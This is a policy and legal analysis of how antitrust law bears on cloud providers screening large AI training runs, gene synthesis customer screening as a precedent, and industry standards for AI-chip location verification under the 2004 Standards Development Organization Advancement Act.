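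Cloud providers' voluntary checks vary. Commenters on an earlier Commerce notice in 2021 said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. A developer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with sales staff, and Egan and Heim note that providers may already run checks then to make sure they get paid. The large clouds therefore probably know who their biggest customers are, but checking that a customer can pay may not show who ultimately owns it or what it is training.

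### One training run on four clouds

Suppose every cloud provider investigates any customer that reaches 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning a run of exactly that size could divide it evenly among four providers. Each would record 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger even the 50 percent alert, so all four would follow their rules without noticing the run.

Splitting a training run across clouds is harder than splitting a bank deposit. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so developers prefer a single large cluster to several distant ones. But a developer could use the clouds one after another, renting 32,000 chips from the first for about 23 days, then saving the partly trained model and continuing on the second. It would need to find four such clusters in succession, which would be difficult during a shortage, and each cloud's sales staff would notice an order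 for 32,000 chips. Clouds could catch this kind of splitting by screening large orders as well as large totals.

A lower threshold would help too. If clouds investigated customers at 10²⁵ operations, the level Anthropic recommends for regulation, the developer would need more than ten clouds to stay below it. But a developer could still hide a smaller run by splitting it.

The November export rule partly addresses the problem by counting chips together across "linked data centers", which share work over a network. It would probably apply to a Chinese company that rented 400 chips at each of two linked sites run by one provider. It may not apply to one that rented 700 chips from each of four unrelated providers, unless the customer's own connections between the sites made them "linked".

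Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers share information to find customers who split their orders among several companies, but they warned that antitrust law might restrict this. They recommended guidance from the antitrust agencies and mentioned statutory protection as another possibility.

A combined total above 10²⁶ would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove that there was a hidden run. Many honest companies use several clouds, and Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training the final version. The developer might also place its four orders through four shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal reporting requirement would expose the owners of such companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

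### Four arrangements and their legal risks

| Arrangement | Would it reveal the split run? | Antitrust treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Each cloud screens alone | No | Little risk, because there is no agreement between competitors |
| Clouds share warnings but decide alone | Yes, if they can match the customer's identity | Rule of reason; defensible if the warnings omit prices and capacity |
| Clouds agree on a common refusal list | Yes, and the customer cannot switch to another member | Group boycott, possibly illegal per se |
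| A statute or rule orders the checks | Yes, if every cloud reports to one agency | Little risk for acts the order requires; private agreements beyond it remain exposed |

The best precedent for sharing warnings is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Contractors could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price, without having to take delivery. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers at once. If prices rose, they claimed all of it and used the surplus elsewhere. The manufacturers pooled their records of these contracts to expose the duplicates. The Supreme Court held that sellers could exchange such information to protect themselves from fraud. It found no agreement on what each manufacturer should do with the information.

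Cloud providers would have a somewhat weaker case than the cement makers, because a developer that splits an order still pays for every chip-hour and may not have lied to anyone. Each provider could strengthen its case by adding a contract term that requires customers to disclose whether they are training the same model elsewhere. A developer that hid its other orders would then be deceiving its supplier, and a warning about it would look more like the exchange the Court approved.

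The antitrust agencies also said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from information about prices or business plans. That reasoning applies better to a warning about stolen credentials than to a report that one of Google's largest customers has ordered 8,000 chips from Amazon.

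Sharing warnings can also have the same effect as a refusal list. If Microsoft warns three competitors about a developer and all three drop that developer within a week, the developer will allege that they agreed to do it. Because Microsoft trains its own models, a court would want to know why it sent the warning. Cloud providers would face less legal risk if their warnings stated facts without recommending a response.

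Sharing a list of customers that the government has already banned creates much less risk. Each cloud provider that refuses to supply them is obeying the law, and the shared list only saves work. But if the providers add names of their own, such as developers that have not signed a safety agreement, the boycott cases would apply.

### When a government order displaces antitrust law

If the Commerce Department ordered each cloud provider to identify its customers and report large training runs, a developer could not easily sue the providers for complying. A court would be reluctant to punish them under antitrust law for doing what another federal law required.

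Regulation can displace antitrust law even when it does not require the conduct at issue. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of popular new share offerings promise to buy more shares later at rising prices, or pay inflated commissions. The Supreme Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust suit, although the Securities and Exchange Commission disapproved of much of the alleged conduct. The Court thought the line between permitted and forbidden practices was so fine that juries in antitrust cases would probably deter some of the cooperation that share offerings need.

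The Court considered whether a regulator had authority over the conduct and used it, whether applying both sets of laws would produce conflicting standards, and whether the conduct was central to the market the regulator supervised. Cloud providers that agreed on a refusal list today would have a weak case under these factors, because Commerce never adopted its customer rule and no agency supervises how American cloud providers treat American developers.

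The proposed rule might not have protected a refusal list from antitrust law even if Commerce had adopted it. A cloud provider could have verified and reported its customers as required and still made its own decisions about whom to serve, so the rule and antitrust law would not have conflicted. The providers' argument would be much stronger if an agency reviewed each joint refusal and had the power to approve or reverse it. Congress could also settle the matter by stating in the statute whether antitrust law still applies.

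Encouragement from officials does not provide the same protection. In the mid-1930s, major oil companies kept up the price of gasoline in the Midwest by buying surplus from independent refiners. When they were prosecuted for price-fixing, they argued that federal officials had known about the buying and supported it. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). The companies had no immunity, even if government employees had "winked at" the program, because Congress had created a procedure for obtaining it and they had not used it.

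The 2024 cloud proposal could have created the same trap. A cloud provider could have earned an exemption from the identity checks by adopting good practices against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* says the department suggested that joining a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing" could count as such a practice. A provider that joined would have been following an official suggestion, not an order. The suggestion would have helped show that sharing data had a legitimate purpose, but it would not have protected members that used the consortium to agree to refuse customers.

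Two lawmakers proposed a more cautious approach, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). If all four providers in the example reported the developer, the department could add up the totals without any provider seeing another's records. But a provider with only a quarter of the run might see nothing suspicious to report. Mandatory reporting at a low threshold would work better.

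### How banks share warnings

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to check their customers, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks voluntarily share information about them. A bank that has registered with the Treasury can tell another registered bank that it suspects a customer of money laundering or financing terrorism. Neither bank is then liable for the disclosure under federal law, state law or a contract. The statute does not mention antitrust law, but its phrase "any law" is broad enough to include it.

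The banks must keep the information confidential and can use it only for limited purposes, including deciding whether to open or keep an account. A bank can therefore act on another's warning. But the immunity covers only the disclosure and the failure to tell the customer about it, not an agreement among banks to turn the customer away or an exchange of information to gain business. It also does not let banks show each other the suspicious activity reports they file with the government.

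A similar law for cloud providers would protect them from antitrust liability for sharing warnings, but not for agreeing on a common list of customers to refuse. The sharing clause of the Schiff-Banks bill takes much the same approach, though a split order alone is not one of the six risks it covers. A provider would need some reason to connect the order with a danger such as weapons development or a Chinese lab's theft of a model.

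Secrecy would do more harm in cloud computing than in banking, because a person whom one bank wrongly suspects can try thousands of others, while very few cloud providers can supply 32,000 chips. If they all turned a developer away because of a mistaken warning, the developer might never find out why. A cloud version of section 314(b) could require providers to tell the developer what they had heard and let it respond, with an exception for criminal investigations.

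### Matching customers without exchanging lists

Egan and Heim also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without showing each other the rest of their lists. Each company scrambles its customers' identifying numbers with its own secret number, then uses that same secret number to scramble the other company's results. A customer on both lists ends up with the same final value.

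For example, suppose a customer's tax number is 3, Amazon's secret number is 5 and Google's is 7. All results are remainders after division by 23.

- Amazon computes 3⁵, which leaves 13, and sends that to Google. Google computes 13⁷, which leaves 9.
- Google computes 3⁷, which leaves 2, and sends that to Amazon. Amazon computes 2⁵, which also leaves 9.

The results match because (3⁵)⁷ equals (3⁷)⁵. A different customer, with tax number 4, would end up as 16. Real systems use numbers so large that neither company can work backward to the other's customers.

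If each cloud listed only customers that had used more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, the four clouds could compare their lists in six pairs and find the developer in every pair. More complex methods can add up a customer's operations across the clouds and reveal only whether the total exceeds 10²⁶. Either way, the clouds would exchange far less commercial information than if they pooled their billing records, which would help them under the rule of reason.

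The method has gaps. Amazon would learn from even a bare match that one of its large customers also buys from Google, which could be useful when the contract comes up for renewal. Google could also enter companies that are not its customers to find out whether they buy from Amazon, so somebody would have to audit the lists. A developer using four shell companies with different tax numbers would produce no match. A developer that completed three-quarters of the run in its own data center and rented the rest would appear on only one cloud's list.

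## Gene synthesis companies as a precedent for screening by suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order have checked their customers for about two decades, mostly with no law requiring it. Their screening is the closest existing case of competing suppliers agreeing on when to refuse a sale because the product could help someone cause a catastrophe.

A customer sends a gene synthesis company a genetic sequence online, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Customers can order oligonucleotides, which are short single strands, or whole genes. Some companies also sell benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms.

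In 2002 scientists in New York showed they could make a working poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. Two years later Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the smallpox virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious felony. The companies began organizing partly to prevent misuse and partly to head off more laws like that one.

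### Two codes and a cheaper method

Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and faded away. Five German companies formed a second group in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with a public database of known sequences, and a human expert would examine the closest match.

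The main cost of screening was the expert's time. According to Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, some orders took a biologist with a doctorate up to two hours to screen, and the average order was worth $10,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, two hours of screening would cost 2 percent of the price of an average order and 20 percent of the price of a $1,000 order. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* notes that screening takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, which favors companies that skip it.

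In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper method. Software would compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences, without involving an expert. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automated method would catch less than many companies' existing checks, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

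The German group completed its code in early November, and two large Chinese companies soon said they would follow it. On November 19, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol that Maurer calls "substantively indistinguishable" from the German code. Maurer helped write that code, as Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported, so he had a stake in the contest. But Epstein and colleagues also found the two documents very similar.

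Maurer credits the outcome largely to big customers. The drug company AstraZeneca attended the Germans' final meeting and made clear that it wanted its suppliers to regulate themselves, though it did not say how strictly. Maurer argues that large buyers can impose a standard on a whole industry even if they don't all agree on it, because a supplier that loses enough of them cannot cover its fixed costs.

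He also blames the US government for stopping progress. Later in November, after lobbying by the American companies, the government issued draft guidance less demanding than what the industry had already accepted. Executives then argued that they were doing more than enough, and talks on further private standards largely stopped. The consortium did later strengthen its protocol, in 2017 and again in 2020.

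### What members promise

Members compare every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with at least one public database. An expert reviews any match, and the company then accepts the order, refuses it or investigates the customer further. Members also check customers' names against government watchlists, ask buyers of regulated sequences how they will use them, and keep records for eight years. Since 2017 they have promised to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

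The five founders had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to their press release, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. IFP also puts its share at roughly 80 percent of the industry, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that it represents a majority of capacity.

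Screening looks much less common when measured by the number of companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known providers, of which only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right if a few large companies make most of the DNA. The count of companies matters more for security, because a terrorist needs only one company that does not screen.

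### The consortium's antitrust position

No antitrust authority appears to have publicly examined or cleared the consortium. This is only weak evidence that it is legal, because agencies investigate few agreements and can close an inquiry without announcing it. A customer that was refused pathogen DNA might also hesitate to sue, since it would have to explain in court why it wanted the DNA. The founders consulted the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State, but none of them can grant antitrust immunity, and the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* that informal government approval did not give the oil companies immunity. At most, the lack of public action suggests that joint screening has not provoked a public fight like the one AI companies faced within a week of Amodei's essay.

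If somebody sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because the refused customers do not compete with the DNA companies and each company reviews its own orders. Some refusals simply carry out the law, since the government already controls the genomes of certain viruses. The promise to refuse other sales is harder to defend. It resembles the agreement in *Indiana Dentists*, where the Court would not accept a safety argument, so the companies would have to show a benefit to competition. They could point to customers such as AstraZeneca that want suppliers who screen.

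A DNA company outside the consortium might have a stronger complaint than a refused customer, particularly if large buyers would deal only with members. The University of California avoids this problem by telling its staff to buy from companies that meet the consortium's criteria or apply equivalent protections, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. An outsider can therefore keep the university's business by matching the checks, without asking competitors for membership. Radiant Burners had no such alternative to the gas association's seal.

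Maurer points out that the Supreme Court never clearly defined the private "tribunals" it condemned in *Fashion Guild*, and that nobody thinks it meant to ban every private standard. Havighurst and Brody, in *Accrediting and the Sherman Act*, call the law on accreditation by competitors "murky". The consortium has worked within that uncertainty since 2009 without its own exemption.

### How well voluntary screening works

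A reporter for *The Guardian* ran the best-known early test in 2006. He ordered a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, 78 base pairs out of about 185,000, using an invented company name and the address of a London house, and received it. One order cannot give a failure rate, and at the time the consortium did not exist and companies did not generally screen such short pieces. Researchers at MIT later ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from many companies, and most shipped them. Shipping such fragments is usually legal, so the result shows weak checks more than broken rules.

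Other evidence is less direct. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance with the government's voluntary guidance was pervasive. By 2024 most large companies screened, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Companies had to demonstrate their screening when they joined the consortium, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) found no requirement to be tested again. A member could therefore let its screening weaken for years and still advertise its membership.

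Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These targets don't measure current practice, but they suggest that people close to the industry think it still falls well short.

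Even perfect screening by suppliers can't catch groups that don't use them. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from a US commission on biotechnology, warned that a sophisticated state or group could make its own DNA without a commercial supplier. Google is in a similar position because it supplies its own computing power.

### From promises to requirements

In 2024 the Biden administration required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, due within 90 days. The White House issued it 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

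Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to verify customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more bases with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

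| Place | Measure | Status | Who would have to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy, November 2026 | Takes full effect in October 2027 | Companies that supply federally funded researchers |
| United States | S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill | Pending | Every company selling to American customers |
| California and New York | State bills | Introduced in 2026 and 2025 | Gene synthesis companies |
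| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | Every company making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance, 2024 | Published | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Private companies |

The European proposal has the largest fines, up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. China has no national rule, although large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the consortium.

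The American policy leaves a substantial gap. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a buyer could also divide an order among several suppliers. A developer could similarly divide a training run among cloud providers. NIST also received a lot of work with no assurance of enough money to do it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*.

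Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would require screening across the whole market. They have a commercial reason to support it, since they already pay for screening and some of their competitors do not. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench large companies, which can comply more easily. Free screening software reduces that danger. One system, SecureDNA, compares orders with its list of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted, so the customer's design stays secret and nobody can copy the list.

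### How far the comparison with cloud computing holds

| Feature | Gene synthesis | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | More than 700 known | Three with over half of sales, and very few able to rent out 32,000 chips |
| Cost of a check | Up to two hours of expert time on an average order of $10,000 (about 2009) | Probably small beside a $139 million training run |
| What is dangerous | Fairly clear for known pathogens, less so for new designs | Unclear, because compute is a poor measure of danger |
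| Effect of a refusal | Usually the loss of one order | Possibly the loss of the customer's next model |
| Suppliers' stakes in customers | No widely reported pattern | Large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI |

Even a $100,000 investigation of a customer would add less than 0.1 percent to the price of the training run, so a cloud provider that checked its largest customers would barely be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Cloud providers also have less need than DNA companies to watch small orders. Maurer observes that a DNA company runs a risk as soon as it offers its product for sale, because one purchase may be enough for an attack. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so rules for cloud providers could exempt small sellers as long as someone checks for large orders split into small ones.

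A customer refused by one DNA company can try hundreds of others, which weakens the screening but helps the consortium defend itself against antitrust claims. Three or four cloud providers could screen nearly everyone who needs 32,000 chips, but their joint refusal would look much more like a boycott because the customer would have few other places to go.

A DNA company can also refuse one sequence and sell the same customer everything else. Its expert can read the order and compare it with pathogens that governments have already listed. New designs are harder to screen, and in 2010 the National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. But a cloud provider normally cannot read its customer's code or data, and no government has a list of dangerous training runs. The provider would have to judge the customer or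 the size of the order, and if it owned part of a competing developer, the customer would have good reason to doubt that judgment.

Maurer's explanation for the success of the DNA standards doesn't fit cloud computing well. AstraZeneca could press its suppliers to screen customers because it expected to pass, but the largest buyers of compute are the frontier developers that cloud providers would be monitoring. These developers might ask for checks on each other, but one that organized its cloud providers to impose them would risk a hub-and-spoke case.

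The federal government, which also buys cloud services, could take AstraZeneca's place by buying them only from providers that verify their largest customers and submit to regular tests. Each provider would then be meeting a buyer's condition and would not need to promise its competitors anything. Like the DNA policy, this would not reach providers that do not want federal business, but few large ones can afford to turn it down.

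AI suppliers could adopt the DNA industry's common methods for checking identity, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders without an antitrust exemption, especially if companies outside the group can meet the same standard without joining. The gene synthesis consortium's experience does not support a joint refusal to supply developers that have not signed a safety agreement, because its members screen for particular sequences and illegitimate buyers, not for whether a laboratory has joined a pact.

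Cloud providers would also need a better way to correct mistaken refusals. When the US government wrote its 2010 guidance for DNA synthesis companies, it rejected an appeals process for refused orders because companies were already free to turn down business for many reasons. A university laboratory can usually cope with a refused order, but a developer refused by every large cloud provider could not, and someone other than its competitors would have to hear its appeal.

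## Safety standards for chips and the law that protects standards bodies

Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a private body that hears appeals and writes technical standards through open and balanced procedures faces lower damages if it loses an antitrust case. Chip designers, cloud providers and developers could use such a body to agree on safety functions for AI chips, but the act does not protect the companies that sit on its committees.

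### What a chip could report

A standard could require a chip to report where it is, how much computing it has done or what software it is running. Location reporting is the closest to ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a check in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key stored in its hardware. The answer identifies the chip, and the response time shows the maximum distance it could be from the server.

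Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers away by fiber. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that smugglers could use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over a landmark server. The check also cannot locate chips while they are in a warehouse or on a ship. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats theft of the secret key as the main security problem, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

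Usage records are less developed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses adapting them to enforce a licensed maximum. A more ambitious design puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The same paper cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes.

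In the third function, attestation, the chip signs a statement about its own identity or the software it has loaded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that chips could also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Many chips already have the basic security features, but verification would require unusually secure versions of them. Even then, a signed statement that a chip is running a certain training program would not show whether the resulting model is dangerous.

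Location checks, the most mature of these functions, can catch smuggling. They are the least useful for a compute limit because they can't show whether a developer with chips in Oregon has trained for longer than it promised.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells chips that customers can track with its Fleet Intelligence software. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It covered more than 100,000 data-center chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines communication delays with data from servers.

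Nvidia gave no start date for its location verification requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also cites an estimate from the research center CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart. Because Nvidia imposed the requirement alone, it raises antitrust questions about dominant suppliers rather than agreements between competitors.

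Congress may soon require something similar of every company that exports advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defense bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location checks, on-site audits or a reliable company's periodic attestations that it still controls the chips. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly to pay ten more employees.

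Huizenga's text would do little to support a safety agreement among American developers. It would not apply to chips in the United States, or direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks. A standard for American data centers, or for counting operations, would have to come from another source.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to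 Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the tracking functions could give hackers a new way in.

Others find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee doubled the main deadline from 180 days to a year and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A 2026 criminal case supports the concern about inspections. Prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers (Avellar and Grunewald).

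By early December, the act was close to passing as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed attaching it and two other chip-export bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* reports that his was the last approval needed (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report chip smuggling. It passed the Senate in May (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

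### What the 2004 act protects

The act amended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint ventures, to give standards bodies three protections. Courts must judge a body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages, with interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. If a claim is frivolous or brought in bad faith, the body can recover its own legal costs.

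To qualify, a body must use procedures with five attributes, which the findings in the U.S. Code help explain:

- **Openness:** people affected by the standard receive notice and can take part.
- **Balance:** no single interest group dominates the work.
- **Due process:** participants can state a position and have the body consider it.
- **Appeal:** they can challenge an adverse decision.
- **Consensus:** the body reaches substantial agreement after considering all objections.

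The meaning of balance has already come up in a lawsuit. NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued Symantec, other software makers and a testing standards body, alleging that they had agreed to avoid testers that did not follow the body's standard. In 2019 the Justice Department filed a statement in the case about what balance requires. An article from Competition Policy International (2019) criticized the department's interpretation as too narrow but acknowledged that there was little precedent.

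The protection covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, certifying products against it and setting a patent policy. It does not cover price-fixing, dividing up a market or unnecessary exchanges of information about costs and prices.

For AI companies, the most important part of the definition of a standards development organization is its last sentence, which excludes "the parties participating in the standards development organization". A separate section preserves existing antitrust law for those participants. Nvidia, Google or Anthropic could therefore follow every rule of a qualifying body and still face triple damages for what they did there.

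### A boiler code and a packed meeting

Congress had reason to treat the body and its members differently. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had used a boiler safety code against a competitor, Hydrolevel. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of these devices until Hydrolevel introduced one with a time delay and won over an important customer.

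A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. He and his colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay would comply. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

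The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though it gained nothing from the scheme. A jury had set Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million before trebling, a figure the appeals court considered too high. Under the 2004 act, a society that had filed notice would owe only the actual loss, but McDonnell & Miller would still owe triple damages.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the abuse of a vote. The National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many governments adopt as law. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

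Allied had complied with the association's rules, but the Court held that this did not make its conduct lawful. Allied also could not claim the protection for lobbying, although governments routinely adopted the code. The jury awarded $3.8 million, which was to be tripled. The 2004 act would not have reduced that award, because Allied was a participant.

### Writing a location-check standard

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a nonprofit standards body begins work on a rule requiring AI chips to respond to a landmark server once a day. The committee has four chip designers, four cloud providers and four frontier developers.

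The body has 90 days, until May 30, to send the Justice Department and the FTC its name, its address and documents describing the work. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register. The limit on damages applies only to lawsuits filed after the notice takes effect. If the committee later decides to add usage records, the body should file again, because the first notice covered only location.

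**Membership.** The committee could be unbalanced even though each group has a third of the seats. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold three of the cloud seats, seven of the twelve members will be competitors in selling models, because all three companies also train them. The body could reduce those seven to a third of the committee by adding nine seats for small developers, chip startups, customers and independent security experts.

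One vote per corporate group and a membership deadline well before each ballot would make it harder to repeat the tactics in *Allied Tube*. The standards body also needs a rule that someone without a stake in the outcome drafts the answers to questions that arise later. For example, a large chip designer might ask whether a startup's chip complies if it sometimes needs a second attempt to answer the server. Having the large designer's own engineer draft the answer would recreate the problem in *Hydrolevel*.

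A chip designer might propose a method for the standard without disclosing that it has applied for a patent on it. With a royalty of $20 per chip on 5 million chips, the company would earn $100 million a year. The standards body can require members to disclose relevant patents and promise to license them on fair terms, and the 2004 act covers such a policy. If the members used the body to set the royalty together, they could lose that protection, because the act excludes agreements on prices.

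The law on members that deceive a standards body is less settled. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), the Third Circuit held that a false promise to license patents fairly could amount to monopolization. A year later, in *Rambus v. FTC*, the D.C. Circuit ruled for a company accused of hiding its patents, because the FTC had not shown that the standards body would have chosen a different technology if it had known about them.

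Each chip designer can decide for itself whether to build in the location check, and each cloud provider can decide whether to require it. The Commerce Department could also accept the standard as a way to comply with the Chip Security Act. Neither approach requires competitors to promise each other anything about sales.

The companies lose the benefit of this separation if they agree to sell only conforming chips, or if the cloud providers agree to buy only those. The act never protected the companies, and the standards body would probably lose its own protection, because a joint promise about sales is not part of writing a standard or certifying products. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court noted that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than agreement on its content, and cited *Radiant Burners*, the case about gas heaters without a seal.

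| Step | Standards body | Member companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and voting | Rule of reason; actual damages after notice | Ordinary antitrust law; triple damages |
| Interpreting the standard and certifying chips | Same protection | Ordinary antitrust law, even if a member's engineer writes the answer |
| Patent policy | Same protection, unless it fixes prices | Ordinary antitrust law |
| Separate decisions to adopt | Not involved | Little risk |
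| Agreement to sell only conforming chips | Probably no protection | Possible group boycott, illegal per se in some cases |

Suppose a biased vote costs the startup $40 million. If the startup wins against both the standards body and the chip designer behind the vote, the body owes at most $40 million plus interest and costs, while the designer can owe $120 million.

### Extending the act to participants

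To extend the act to the companies, Congress would have to add participants to the rule-of-reason provision, remove their exclusions from the limits on damages and legal costs, and repeal the section that preserves existing law for them. It should also require standards bodies to name the participants in their notices, as joint ventures already must do for their members.

The amended act would also need an explicit ban on boycotts. The current list of excluded conduct includes price and market division agreements but not joint refusals to deal. That omission matters less while the companies are unprotected, but if the act covered them, they could argue that a promise to sell only conforming chips was part of their standards work. Congress could limit participants' protection to research, drafting, testing and voting, and deny it to any company that packed a vote or hid a patent.

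Such an amendment would mainly lower damages, because courts already judge most standard-setting under the rule of reason. Companies that want to test a location check together can also register a research joint venture, which protects the participants themselves. They could then give their results to a standards body. The joint venture's protection doesn't cover an agreement about which chips each company may sell.

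The Schiff-Banks bill would do more than reduce antitrust damages for companies that share information or assistance about a covered security risk. But a location check aimed at smuggled chips might not address any of the bill's six risks, and the bill's sharing clause excludes boycotts.

The strongest reason to leave participants out of the law's protection is that they can profit from a biased standard. Congress noted in 2004 that standards bodies themselves do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations in their work. Suppose a chip designer could gain $30 million by keeping a startup's chips out of the standard. This would cost the startup $40 million, and the designer would have a one-in-three chance of losing in court. With triple damages, the designer would expect to pay $40 million, so the scheme would not be worthwhile. With actual damages, it would expect to pay about $13 million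 and would still profit.

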